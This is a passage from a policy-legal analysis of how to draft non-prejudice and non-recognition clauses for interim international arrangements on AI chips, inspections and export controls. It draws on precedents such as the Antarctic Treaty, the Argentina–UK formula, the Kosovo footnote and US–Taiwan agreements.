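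In an AI arrangement, the parties need to name the positions that the non-prejudice clause protects. The convention that contains the maritime sentence requires neighbours to work towards a final boundary, which then gives each area to one state. Governments have not undertaken to reach a final settlement of authority over chips, and several of them may validly regulate the same data centre at the same time. A clause adapted from the maritime sentence, such as "without prejudice to the final settlement", might therefore protect nothing.

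Two governments can, however, create a small general rule between themselves, as Argentina and the United Kingdom did. Their formula covers "any similar subsequent meetings", and the *Joint Statement of 15 February 1990* (British and Argentine Governments, 1990) confirmed that it applied to their next meeting "and its consequences". Under its protection they set up an interim system for announcing military movements. Each side had to give 25 days' written notice before moving four or more warships in the area, and had to accept an observer ship from the other side during manoeuvres. Various provisional understandings on practical questions followed, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Present situation*.

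An exporting state and a host could agree on one non-prejudice clause and apply it to chip counts, remote tests and incident reports as needed. They would not have to renegotiate it each time, and a technical team in a hurry would be less likely to leave the clause out.

### What the clause applies to

A clause that begins "Nothing in this arrangement shall be interpreted as" covers only the arrangement's text. It would stop the exporting state from relying on the host's signature, but after a year of monthly visits, the exporting state would cite the visits instead.

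The Antarctic Treaty's negotiators dealt with this risk in article IV. Article IV(1) covers the text of the treaty, and article IV(2) covers "acts or activities taking place while the present Treaty is in force". They needed the second paragraph because a state can strengthen a claim to territory by behaving as its owner, for example by running a base there. Similarly, if the host's officials have checked licence conditions twelve times under a compute arrangement, a clause that covers only the text would still let the exporting state cite those checks, which are its best evidence.

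The Argentina–UK formula is wider still because it covers the conduct of the meetings as well as their content, so neither side can rely on how the other behaved in them. It also covers acts by "third parties", which for compute would include the companies that run the data centres.

The formula protects an act only if it is carried out "as a consequence and in implementation" of something agreed. The Argentine Foreign Ministry describes the formula more broadly, as covering declarations and acts that occur as a consequence of what the two sides agreed. The difference could matter for a minister's speech about the talks, which might be a consequence of an agreement without implementing any part of it. A government that wants to protect public statements should therefore name them in the clause.

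The formula also leaves a gap at the start, because its wording covers only the October meeting and later ones, and the two delegations had already met in New York in August 1989. Arrangements on AI often follow months of calls, visits and draft texts, in which officials may use careless words. The clause should reach back to a stated date, preferably the date of the first contact.

A draft can include its own non-prejudice wording while the parties are still negotiating terms. A joint US-Soviet draft of the agreement meant to follow SALT I, held by the Ford Library, has a footnote explaining that the word "Agreement" was "without prejudice to the form" of the document. The American side had suggested it. A foreign safety agency could add a similar footnote if a developer's draft called its remote tests "exports" and the two sides had not yet agreed on another word.

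Two kinds of conduct deserve a specific mention in an AI clause:

- Licence applications and requests for exemptions, which a host may have to file simply to get the chips delivered.
- Automatic reports. Software or sensors in a data centre might send usage data to the exporting state every hour, and a lawyer could argue that a data feed is not an "act" of the host at all.

A suitable trigger would be "the negotiation, text and performance of this arrangement since [date], including licence applications, automatic reports and the acts of data centre operators".

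### Which positions it protects

The phrase "legal position" is broad, so it can cover a dispute that neither side foresaw, and the parties don't have to negotiate a list. But like a reservation of "all its rights", it lets the exporting state argue that the host had no position on a particular subject for the clause to protect.

A list avoids that argument. For compute and model access, it could preserve each party's position, "including any objection, on whose law governs":

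- the licensing of chips, including after delivery;
- remote access to computing power and models;
- powers to evaluate a model or demand access to it;
- the inspection of data centres.

The wording is neutral because "whose law governs" does not imply that any party's law governs. "The exporting state's licensing powers" would describe the same subject but imply that those powers exist.

A list brings a different risk, because a lawyer can argue that the parties deliberately left out whatever is missing. If the list omitted the weights of a model trained on the chips, the exporting state might say that the host had accepted its authority over the weights. The drafter can reduce this risk by protecting "all legal positions, present or future, including" those on the list. This combination is better than either version alone because the general words cover issues the parties did not foresee,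 and the list proves that they disagreed about the main subjects.

#### Unasserted claims and objections

The Antarctic Treaty protects some positions that a drafter could easily overlook. Article IV(1)(b) preserves any "basis of claim", including one arising from the activities of a state's nationals. A state that had explored the continent without claiming any of it could therefore still make a claim if the treaty ended. Article IV(1)(c) preserves each party's view on whether to recognise other states' claims, so a state with no claim of its own could keep its objections.

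Both are useful in AI arrangements. A host state that has not yet passed a data centre law would want to preserve its basis for passing one. A government whose safety agency tests foreign models may claim no authority over those models but still object strongly if the developer's home state decides who can test them.

#### Claims that the clause leaves out

The Argentina–UK formula protects only positions on sovereignty and jurisdiction. In the statement's next paragraph, each government undertook not to pursue claims against the other for loss or damage from the hostilities, or from other actions around the islands before 1989. This waiver is compatible with the formula because the two deal with different claims.

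A host should also check that the clause covers its own claims. If it has paid for chips that the exporting state then blocked, a clause on "jurisdiction" would not preserve its claim to compensation. The host would have to add that claim to the list and make sure that no other provision waives it.

#### One-sided clauses

An exporting state might offer this sentence: "Nothing in this arrangement limits the exporting state's authority under its export control laws." It resembles a reservation of rights, but the host would be signing a statement that assumes the authority exists. It also protects none of the host's own rights.

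In their joint statement, Argentina and the United Kingdom gave each government its own paragraph, in almost identical words, and added that the talks did not amount to recognition of or support for either position. They had the statement circulated to the General Assembly and the Security Council under a joint letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 October 1989*, 1989), so neither government could later say that it had not seen the other's reservation. The European Commission left room for that claim when it addressed its Pax Silica statement only to the EU's own member states.

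#### New claims during the arrangement

A clause that protects existing positions does not stop a party from improving its own. Article IV(2) of the Antarctic Treaty therefore prohibits new territorial claims, and the enlargement of existing ones, while the treaty is in force. The Argentina–UK formula has no such standstill. On the day the two governments issued it, the leader of the British delegation announced that the United Kingdom would extend the territorial sea around the Falklands from three to twelve nautical miles, as he had told the Argentine delegation in advance. Because the extension did not implement anything agreed in Madrid, the formula did not cover it, and Argentina would have had to object separately.

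A full standstill on compute would be hard to obtain, because the exporting state would have to promise not to tighten its controls for a year, whatever it learned about smuggling or a new model's abilities, and the host would have to delay its own data centre laws. A more realistic clause would require each party to give 30 days' notice of any new rule affecting the chips, and would provide that a party that keeps cooperating after the notice does not thereby accept the rule. The host would still be wise to object in writing.

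### Use as evidence

"Without prejudice" means the arrangement leaves a party's position unchanged. A lawyer can accept that and still argue that the party's conduct is evidence of what its position had been all along. For example, an exporting state might concede that inspections created no new authority, but argue that the host state allowed them because it already believed the export rules applied.

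The Antarctic Treaty and the Argentina–UK formula both address this argument. Under article IV(2), acts during the treaty's life cannot be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim to sovereignty. The 1989 version uses "affirming, supporting, or denying". Each verb excludes a different use:

- "Asserting" or "affirming" prevents the exporting state from resting its whole claim on the inspections.
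- "Supporting" prevents it from using them as one piece of evidence among many, which is how a careful lawyer would use them.
- "Denying" protects the exporting state. If its inspectors applied for local permits, the host could not cite the applications as proof that only its own law governed the building.

The SALT I and Law of the Sea wording contains none of these verbs. The omission may do little harm for a boundary or a missile limit, because the rule specifies the future result that must stay open. It would matter more in a dispute over compute, where a party's past conduct is likely to be the main evidence.

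The clause should bar only some uses of inspection records. Suppose the host declares 10,000 chips and the inspectors find 9,700. If the clause said that "no record of an inspection may be used for any purpose", the exporting state couldn't prove that 300 chips were missing. The Antarctic and Argentine clauses avoid this problem by barring the use of acts only in relation to claims of sovereignty or jurisdiction. An AI clause should have the same limit and add that either party may use the records to show whether the other has kept its promises under the arrangement.

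Drafters can also write that "no act shall constitute a basis for" a claim, that "neither party shall invoke any act" in support of one, or both. A tribunal can apply the first wording directly. The second is a promise, so in a binding arrangement a government would breach it merely by citing the inspections in its next negotiation over chips. Both are worth including because most of these disputes are unlikely to reach a court.

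### Expiry, renewal and later documents

In the chip-counting example, the exporting state makes its argument after the year has ended. A clause that expired with the arrangement would no longer protect the host by then.

The Antarctic wording is ambiguous about what happens after the treaty ends. The phrase "while the present Treaty is in force" describes when the acts take place, which suggests that they would remain neutral permanently. But one could also argue that the whole of article IV would lapse with the treaty. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties favours the first reading, because it provides that ending a treaty does not normally affect a legal situation created by performing it. That default rule applies only to treaties, so it would not help a host that had signed a memorandum. The United Kingdom and Iceland removed the doubt in 1973 by covering termination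 expressly. A single sentence is enough: "This paragraph continues to apply after the arrangement ends, for whatever reason."

Renewals need attention too, because temporary arrangements can last a long time. BIICL describes a fishing agreement that Norway and the Soviet Union concluded in 1978 for a disputed part of the Barents Sea. The agreement was for one year and renewable. Norway and the Soviet Union, later succeeded by Russia, renewed it continuously until a treaty on their final boundary took effect in 2011.

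Governments may also renew an arrangement late. If a chip-counting arrangement expired on 31 March and the parties extended it on 20 April, the clause might not cover inspections between those dates. The clause should cover renewals and any cooperation that continues while the parties discuss renewal.

A long arrangement can leave a protected position with little practical value. In 2006 Australia and Timor-Leste signed a treaty on oil and gas in the Timor Sea that was without prejudice to their final seabed boundary. The treaty also barred both states from asking a court or tribunal to fix that boundary during the treaty's planned 50-year life. BIICL calls the treaty a provisional arrangement "of a peculiarly enduring nature". Timor-Leste later challenged its validity in arbitration. A host should be wary if the exporting state offers a generous non-prejudice clause together with a promise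 not to contest export rules in any forum.

Later documents can weaken the clause by accident. An inspection protocol might describe the chips in new terms, and a lawyer could argue that it replaced the earlier text. The Antarctic parties guarded against this when they added environmental rules. Under article 4 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, the protocol supplements the treaty and does not modify or amend it, so the treaty's article IV is unchanged. A technical annex on cameras or access logs should contain a similar line.

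### Precedent and reliance

SALT I is the best model for a clause that keeps interim terms from setting a precedent. A freeze preserves each side's existing numbers, so a side with fewer launchers has reason to fear that the temporary numbers will become permanent. Article VII left both governments free to demand different limits in the next agreement. It did not protect a claim of legal authority, because neither government claimed authority over the other's missiles.

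Because of that limit, article VII is a poor template for the whole clause. It is still a useful addition, because temporary inspections can influence the next agreement, as the temporary acceptance of the red crescent did. A sentence modelled on SALT I would provide that the number of chips, the rooms open to inspectors and the frequency of visits do not prejudice the terms of any later arrangement. The host's negotiators could cite it if the exporting state described inspections as established practice, although the exporting state could still insist on them.

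The parties should decide whether the clause covers only their future dealings with each other or also those with other countries. An exporting state negotiating with five hosts would probably want the wider version, so that a concession to one did not become the minimum demand of the other four.

None of the four models expressly excludes reliance, which a state must show to establish estoppel. A drafter could add that neither party "has relied or will rely on the other's cooperation as a statement about legal authority". Without the last six words, the exporting state, which approved 20,000 chips because the host promised inspections, might seem to have agreed that it could not rely on that promise. Like the rest of the clause, the added sentence would offer little protection against a separate written assurance such as the trade minister's letter.

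### Priority over the operative rules

Suppose the clause reserves the host's position on export controls, but an inspection rule refers to "chips subject to the exporting state's regulations". The host would want the clause to prevail, so it could add: "If any other provision appears to conflict with this paragraph, this paragraph prevails."

That wording may go too far. The host could refuse to admit inspectors by claiming that their presence conflicted with its reserved position, and the exporting state could stop approving chip exports for the same reason. The arrangement would then fail, even though both states had preserved their legal positions.

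Two articles of the Antarctic Treaty show how the wording of a non-prejudice clause changes what it protects. Article IV preserves claims and positions, and no party can use it to avoid an inspection. Article VI, on the high seas, preserves "the rights, or the exercise of the rights" of any state under international law. Preserving the exercise of a right lets a state keep using it despite the treaty, which was deliberate for the high seas. If a chip arrangement preserved "the exercise of each party's rights", the host could argue that it was entitled to refuse inspections at any time.

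A better priority sentence would govern interpretation only. It could provide that the paragraph prevails "on any question of what this arrangement implies about legal authority" and that it "does not excuse a party from performing" the other provisions. Even with this sentence, the parties should identify the chips by model and serial number.

Sometimes the parties must settle one question of jurisdiction for the arrangement to work. Under article VIII(1) of the Antarctic Treaty, inspectors and exchanged scientists are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country for what they do in the course of their functions. The same sentence makes this rule without prejudice to the parties' positions on jurisdiction over everyone else in Antarctica. This approach would work well for data centres. If a foreign inspector damaged a server, both governments would need to know whose courts could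 deal with it. They could settle that question for inspectors and reserve their positions on the operator, its staff and its customers.

### What a model AI treaty does instead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China could adopt, but none of its fifteen articles contains a non-prejudice clause. The treaty would ban AI training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

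The draft relies heavily on the word "jurisdiction" without defining it. Under articles IV and V, each party must control training and chips "within its jurisdiction". If a US company ran a data centre in Malaysia, both governments could claim jurisdiction over it. Scher and colleagues consider a similar overlap in their commentary on research, where a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. They say each state must stop the part it can reach. This avoids gaps in enforcement, and no state has to prove that it alone has authority. But each party must also submit a register of its chip clusters. If the United States listed the Malaysian chips and Malaysia said nothing, an American lawyer could later cite that silence to support a US claim of jurisdiction.

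The draft also settles some contested legal questions that a cautious government would want to reserve. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" to prevent superintelligence, which can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The parties would recognise that self-defence may require pre-emptive action, and would agree not to treat actions that meet the article's conditions as aggression. A state that joined to secure limits on training would therefore also accept a broad view of when force is lawful. Article XV(4) begins with the familiar words "Nothing in this Article", but it keeps Protective Actions available against a state that has withdrawn.

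Two other provisions deal with sovereignty indirectly. The commentary suggests a separate arrangement for Taiwan, like the one that lets international nuclear inspectors work there. Under article XV, a party may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", but must give twelve months' notice and either remove its covered chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

A permanent treaty can defensibly leave out a general reservation. Scher and colleagues want to settle who may do what, and regard the threat of Protective Actions as central to making the treaty work. If every party reserved its position on the use of force, that threat would be less credible.

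The omission is harder to justify in the steps that lead up to the treaty. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path on which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information each year about the locations and capacities of data centres and give each other advance notice of large training runs. These would be interim arrangements between rivals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist. If the talks collapsed after three years of disclosures, either government could cite those disclosures as proof that the other had accepted a duty to disclose. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing to a formula like the one from Madrid at the first stage, with a sentence based on SALT I to keep the terms of the final treaty open.

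## Drafting the non-recognition clause

A non-recognition clause addresses the other party's claims, whereas a non-prejudice clause protects the government's own legal position. To draft a non-recognition clause, the drafter therefore has to know whether the government rejects the other party's claimed status or its claims of control.

A claim to status is usually a claim to be a state, while a claim to authority is a claim to regulate a subject, such as chips or remote access to models. A government can accept either one and reject the other. Malaysia recognises the United States as a state but could still deny that US export law governs a data centre in Johor. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state but accepts that officials in Taipei regulate Taiwan's chip factories. If Malaysia signed a text under which nothing "constitutes recognition of any participant as a state", the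 clause would cover US statehood, which Malaysia already accepts, but not US authority over the data centre.

### Implied recognition

A state can recognise another expressly or implicitly, through its conduct. Establishing full diplomatic relations normally implies recognition. Holding trade talks or joining the same multilateral treaty usually does not, because governments do both with entities they refuse to recognise. The test is whether the state intended to recognise the other, and under Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty among American states, recognition is tacit when an act implies the intention to recognise a new state.

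A non-recognition clause can be very effective on status because it is direct evidence of what the parties intended. It becomes less convincing as their conduct gets closer to what only states do with each other, and few people would believe it if the parties exchanged ambassadors.

A clause that denies intention is less effective on questions of authority, because an exporting state that argues estoppel relies on what the host appeared to accept. The host's private intention may therefore not matter.

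### Kosovo's footnote

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. Most EU members recognise it as a state, but Spain and a few others do not, so the EU has no common position. EU institutions deal with Kosovo anyway and attach a footnote to its name. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1135* (2020), which appointed an EU representative there, the footnote begins, "This designation is without prejudice to positions on status".

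The footnote adds that the name is in line with UN Security Council resolution 1244 of 1999 and the International Court of Justice's 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. Serbia can point to the resolution, which reaffirmed the territorial integrity of Yugoslavia, then including Kosovo. Kosovo can point to the opinion, which found that the declaration did not violate international law.

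The EU's association agreement with Kosovo has a fuller clause. Under article 2, none of the agreement's "terms, wording or definitions" amounts to recognition of Kosovo as an independent state by the EU, or by individual member states "where they have not taken such a step". Without those last words, members that had already recognised Kosovo might have seemed to be withdrawing recognition. The EU usually signs association agreements together with its members, but it concluded this one alone, so Spain, which does not recognise Kosovo, never had to sign a treaty with it.

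Article 2 covers the agreement's text and does not mention acts under it. Spain's later court case concerned such an act.

### *Spain v Commission*

In March 2019 the European Commission allowed Kosovo's telecoms regulator to participate, without voting rights, in the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), a forum where national regulators share expertise and adopt non-binding guidance. Spain asked the EU's courts to annul the decision. It lost in the General Court in 2020 and appealed to the Court of Justice, which ruled in January 2023. Kassoti's *Introductory Note to Case C-632/20 P* reprints the judgment with a commentary.

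#### Status

EU law allows regulators from "third countries" to participate in BEREC if those countries have made agreements with the EU to that effect. Spain argued that "country" means "state", so Kosovo did not qualify. The General Court disagreed, reasoning that "country" is the broader term. The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning because the Polish, Estonian and several other versions of the regulation use only the word for "state". It still found that Kosovo qualified, holding that the rule could not work effectively unless the EU could treat a territory it had not recognised in the same way as a third country, so long as this did not infringe international law.

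Spain also argued that admitting the regulator could amount to implicit recognition of Kosovo, which the Commission would then have imposed on every member state. The Court of Justice disagreed for two reasons. First, the Commission had put the Kosovo footnote on its decision, and the association agreement contained similar statements. Second, the decision only carried out that agreement and the BEREC regulation, and Spain did not dispute the lawfulness of either. The footnote clearly helped, but the Court did not say whether it would have been enough alone.

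Kassoti thinks the Court of Justice did not need to discuss international law, because the express disclaimers had already settled any question of recognition. Kassoti also criticises the Court for relying on the 2010 opinion, which dealt only with the declaration of independence and left open whether Kosovo was a state. Both criticisms are persuasive, and the first suggests that a clear disclaimer deserves more weight than the Court gave it.

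The Court of Justice observed, however, that by concluding several agreements with Kosovo, the EU had recognised Kosovo's capacity to conclude them, despite the disclaimers. A party that denies only statehood in its clause can still concede this lesser status. A government that wants to avoid even that concession needs to sign with another entity, such as an institute or a company.

#### The Commission's competence

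Spain still won the case, on a point unrelated to Kosovo's status. The Commission had set the terms for Kosovo's regulator to participate by itself. Under the regulation, BEREC and its support office should have agreed those terms with the regulator, subject to the Commission's prior approval. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission lacked the power to adopt it, and ordered the Commission to pay Spain's costs. It kept the decision's effects in place for up to six months so that the right bodies could agree on new terms.

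The document was annulled because the wrong body adopted it, not because of the footnote. Even a good clause cannot make up for a lack of authority, so if a foreign safety agency offers to sign an arrangement on model testing, the other side should check that the agency has the power to do so.

The case resembles AI cooperation more closely than the fisheries disputes do, because it concerned a technical regulator joining a group of its counterparts. The EU could use the same footnote to admit an unrecognised territory's experts to a network of model testers. But the judges applied EU law to an EU decision, and their ruling would not bind an international tribunal.

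### Agreements with Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its manufacturers' shipment records would greatly help anyone trying to count chips abroad. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as part of its territory.

The United States handles the problem mainly through its choice of signatories. Under the Taiwan Relations Act and an executive order on "unofficial relations", US agencies generally deal with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), whose counterpart is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). AIT and TECRO sign the agreements, but the US government publicly acknowledges them. For example, the Federal Register's *Agreements in Force as of December 31, 2011* (2012) gave official notice of those then in force.

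On 12 February 2026, AIT and TECRO signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which also covers chip exports. It refers to "the authorities of the territory represented by" each office where a treaty would normally refer to governments. Each office acts through a "Designated Representative", which is the Office of the US Trade Representative for AIT and the Office of Trade Negotiations in Taiwan's cabinet for TECRO. Government officials therefore do the work, although neither government is a party to the agreement.

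The drafters defined "territory" differently for each side. The American definition includes the territorial sea and waters where the United States has "sovereign rights or jurisdiction". The Taiwanese definition gives only the name that Taiwan uses in the World Trade Organization, the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Another definition refers to authorities "with jurisdiction that extends throughout the territory represented by TECRO". The drafters thus accepted, without describing the island as a state, that authorities in Taipei govern it.

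The agreement is drafted less carefully on American authority over chips. Under article 5.2(3), TECRO must "align its export control rules" with US rules, particularly the foreign direct product rule, on which the US bases its claims over chips made in Taiwan with American machines. Taipei can argue that it promised only to change its own law, which would be unnecessary if the US rule already governed its factories. Washington can reply that Taipei would not have promised to copy a rule it considered unlawful. The wording favors Taipei, but the promise would make it awkward for Taipei to protest against the US rule later. Adding "in the exercise of their own authority" after the reference to TECRO's rules would have helped.

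The public announcements named the parties more loosely than the text did. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) describes the agreement as "between the United States of America and Taiwan", "under the auspices of" the two offices, and lists Taiwan's vice premier by title among those who attended. Digital Policy Alert (2026), an outside database of technology rules, lists the parties as the United States and "Chinese Taipei". Negotiators cannot control the names outsiders use, but they can agree on the wording of their own press releases.

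### Taiwan's part in Pax Silica

Taiwan has taken part in the US-led Pax Silica initiative without signing its declaration. The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants and guest contributors it published before the December 2025 launch. Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, later insisted that Taiwan had been "at the table", according to Focus Taiwan, part of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

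On 27 January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a separate joint statement in which they agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to coordinate closely with the signatories, Focus Taiwan reported. A deputy minister represented Taiwan at the June summit. By November the State Department's website listed 25 signatories and described Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant", according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

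The separate statement gave Taiwan a role without asking the other members to sign anything with it, so none of them had to consider whether signing implied recognition. The drawback for Taiwan became clearer on 15 November, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the "undersigned participants" resolve to set up working groups "among us", including one on supply chains. Taiwan, the main producer of advanced AI chips, did not sign and so has no guaranteed place in that group.

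The three governments describe Taiwan's role differently:

- **Taipei** wants its participation to be visible. Its foreign minister called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in an article in November. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs referred to "both countries" in its account of the January meeting, whereas the president's office wrote more neutrally of "the two sides" in *President Lai attends AmCham Taiwan 2026 Hsieh Nien Fan* (2026).
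- **Beijing** objects to official dealings. When the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal in January 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China opposed any agreement with sovereignty implications or an official character between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with China, according to Blick's *La Chine se sent menacée par l'accord USA-Taïwan*.
- **Washington** praises Taiwan while avoiding the question of status. In its November reply to the foreign minister's article, the State Department called Taiwan a trading partner, a global leader in several fields and a "vibrant democracy".

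The English version of Guo's sentence in TAG24's *China lashes out at Taiwan's new semiconductor deal with US* omits the phrase about sovereignty and official character, which makes China appear to oppose every agreement. The full sentence leaves some room for unofficial technical arrangements, though it may be small in practice, since Guo was objecting to a deal about tariffs and chip factories.

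China's response to the San Francisco Declaration was more general. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan was not a signatory, so Beijing had less reason to bring up the issue of Taiwan's status.

### Cooperating without accepting authority

A host that disputes an exporting state's authority over chips can still do most of what that state wants, provided it gives its own legal reason for doing so.

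Suppose the exporting state's regulator writes to a data centre operator and demands customer records "as required by" its regulations. If the host's ministry tells the operator to comply, the exporting state can cite the demand and the reply together as acceptance that its regulations apply. The ministry could instead collect the records under the host's own law and send them with a covering note: "The ministry provides these records voluntarily. It does not accept that your regulations apply to the operator." The ministry should write its own letter rather than complete the regulator's form, which may have a box for citing the legal provision under which an answer is required.

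Inspectors should come by invitation. The host can specify the dates, rooms and chips in a letter, send its own officials along, and ask the inspectors to record what they counted without deciding whether the operator complied with foreign law. The exporting state's concern is that accepting an invitation might suggest that only the host may regulate the building, so the host can also disclaim that in the letter.

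Licence conditions are harder to handle, because the exporting state usually wants a promise to obey them. The host can instead copy their substance into an annex. A promise that operators "will not rent chips to the companies in Annex B" has much the same practical effect as a promise to "comply with the exporting state's licence conditions", but the duty comes from the arrangement rather than from the licence.

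The exporting state gives up the power to change Annex B on its own. If it blacklists another company in the fourth month, the annex stays the same until both sides agree to change it. The exporting state may therefore ask for wording that covers the conditions "as amended from time to time". A host that agrees to those words loses most of the benefit of the annex, because a foreign regulator could then change the duties of the host's operators without the host's consent.

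### Names, signatures, titles and references to law

Readers may see the names and titles in an arrangement before they reach the clause, so the wording should be consistent throughout. Several agreements with Taiwan can serve as models. In an exchange of letters on textiles, TECRO (1997) addressed the head of AIT as "Chairman of the Board and Managing Director", with no diplomatic rank. In their agreement on privileges and immunities, AIT and TECRO (2013) referred to "the laws of their respective authorities". The American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020) describes the two offices as acting "on behalf of their respective authorities", which makes clear that they are representatives without calling those they represent governments.

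| Part of the text | Wording that could imply acceptance | More cautious wording | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party names | "The Government of the Republic of X" | The names of two offices, or "participants", or a place name with a footnote | Ministers and the press may use other names |
| Signature block | "For the Government of X" | "For the Office, on behalf of its authorities" | It admits that the authorities exist and can make commitments |
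| Titles of officials | "Ambassador" or "Minister" | The person's title in the office that signs | Photographs and press releases may show the official title |
| Foreign law | "The law applicable to the chips" | "The rules that the exporting state considers applicable" | The exporting state may want firmer words |

The first three rows mostly concern status. Two governments that recognise each other can use their normal names and titles, and should concentrate on the references to law.

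A footnote can also deal with a disputed technical term. The San Francisco Declaration uses the American term "super intelligence", with a note that for some participants it "refers to" artificial intelligence, so nobody had to give up their preferred word. A host and an exporting state that disagreed about "licensed chips" could add the footnote "For some participants, this term refers only to the chips listed in Annex A."

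The clause itself should have one sentence on status and another on authority, so that the parties can drop either if they do not need it:

- "Nothing in this arrangement, and no act under it, implies recognition of any participant as a state or government by a participant that has not already recognised it."
- "A participant that answers a request, admits a visitor or observes a condition under this arrangement does not thereby accept another participant's authority over the chips, models, premises or persons concerned."

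The sentence on status takes its ending from the Kosovo agreement but also covers acts, as article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does. The sentence on authority lists the conduct an exporting state is most likely to cite.

### Limits of the clause

A non-recognition clause cannot undo an express acceptance elsewhere in the text. If the preamble provides that the participants "recognise the exporting state's licensing authority over the chips", a tribunal would have to reconcile that sentence with the clause's general denial, and the more specific words would probably prevail. The host's best argument would be that it recognised the authority only for the purposes of the arrangement. Deleting the sentence from the preamble would be much safer.

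An acceptance outside the text can be just as damaging to a carefully drafted clause, even if it is only a minister's spoken remark to an ambassador. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would not make difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to those words in 1933, in a dispute over the eastern part of the island.

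The other side may also find the clause politically unacceptable. Kosovo accepted an agreement whose second article denies that the EU recognises it, but Taipei might refuse a text that drew similar attention to its status. Beijing might refuse to join any arrangement that Taiwan had signed, whatever the disclaimer, because it objects to official dealings as well as to what others may infer from them. Separate documents may then be the only workable form. If the United States and China agreed to count chips, Washington could obtain Taiwanese shipment records through AIT and TECRO, and the text with China would not need to mention Taiwan.

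An exporting state might object to the sentence on authority for domestic reasons. If its government signed a statement that the host "does not recognise" its export law, a company on trial for smuggling chips could quote that statement in court. The exporting state would probably accept the wording "this arrangement does not decide whose law applies" more easily. The host gives up little by agreeing to this wording, as long as it sends the exporting state its own written objection before signing.

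## Writing and applying the interim rules without contradicting the clause

A host can agree on a careful reservation and then contradict it in the operative rules. Suppose paragraph 2 of the chip-counting arrangement preserves the host's position on export controls, but paragraph 7 requires data centre operators to "apply to the exporting state for permission" before they move a chip. Each application gives the exporting state another record of an operator in the host state asking its permission. The host can argue that paragraph 2 covers the applications, but it would not need to if operators only had to give notice.

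### Wording that implies authority

A drafter can test each rule by assuming that neither party has legal authority over the other's chips and asking whether the rule still makes sense. A notification requirement passes, since an operator can notify a state that has no authority over it, but a licensing requirement fails because applying for a licence makes sense only if the state receiving the application has the power to refuse it.

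| Safer wording | Wording that implies authority | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The host "will refrain from" exporting the chips | The host "is not permitted to" export the chips | A party that refrains is limiting itself, while a permission needs someone who can give or withhold it |
| The operator "will notify" the exporting state | The operator "will apply for a licence" | A notice only informs, while an application invites a decision |
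| Inspectors visit "at the host's invitation" | Inspectors "have the right to enter" | An invitation shows that the host decides who enters, while a right might have existed before the arrangement |
| "No more than 5,000 chips" | "No more than the exporting state's regulations allow" | Both parties set the first limit, while one party's officials set the second and can change it |

"Is not permitted to" is ambiguous because the prohibition could come from the arrangement or from elsewhere. "Under this arrangement, neither party may" would remove most of the risk of contradicting the reservation. A right to inspect is also compatible with a reservation if the arrangement creates the right, as the Antarctic Treaty does. An exporting state worried that the host might cancel invitations to inspect could accept "the host grants inspectors access on the dates in Annex C", which shows where the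 right comes from and when it ends.

Some agreements may penalise a party that refuses to cooperate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A host that accepted such a presumption could hardly call its invitations voluntary, but its duty to issue them would still come from the arrangement, not from the exporting state's law.

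Notification becomes risky when the operator has to wait for an answer, because a requirement to give ten days' notice and then wait for "confirmation" is in effect a licence requirement. The rule should let the operator proceed on the stated date whether or not it receives a reply. The exporting state would lose the power to stop a transfer, though it could still have a right to call for talks within the ten days.

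The parties can copy a list of restricted companies or a numerical limit into an annex, but for a limit they also need to define the unit there. If they borrowed the US threshold of 12 million units of aggregate processing performance without defining the unit, they would have to look it up in the US regulations, and the US government could change the limit by changing the unit's formula.

### Measures proposed for AI agreements

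*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and four would have an authority approve training runs in advance. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not friction over sovereignty, so a negotiator who borrows a measure still has to check what it implies about authority.

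#### Chip registers

A chip register records where each chip is and usually who owns it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more demanding version in which a data centre also logs how its chips have been used. A verifier checks the log and works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

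If the exporting state's licensing agency keeps the register and files each chip under a licence number, registration looks like part of the licensing system. A joint secretariat could keep the register instead, or each government could keep its own and exchange copies. Entries should refer to chips "located in" a country. Two governments that both claim authority over the same data centre can agree on where it is, but the wording "chips under the host's jurisdiction" would reopen their dispute.

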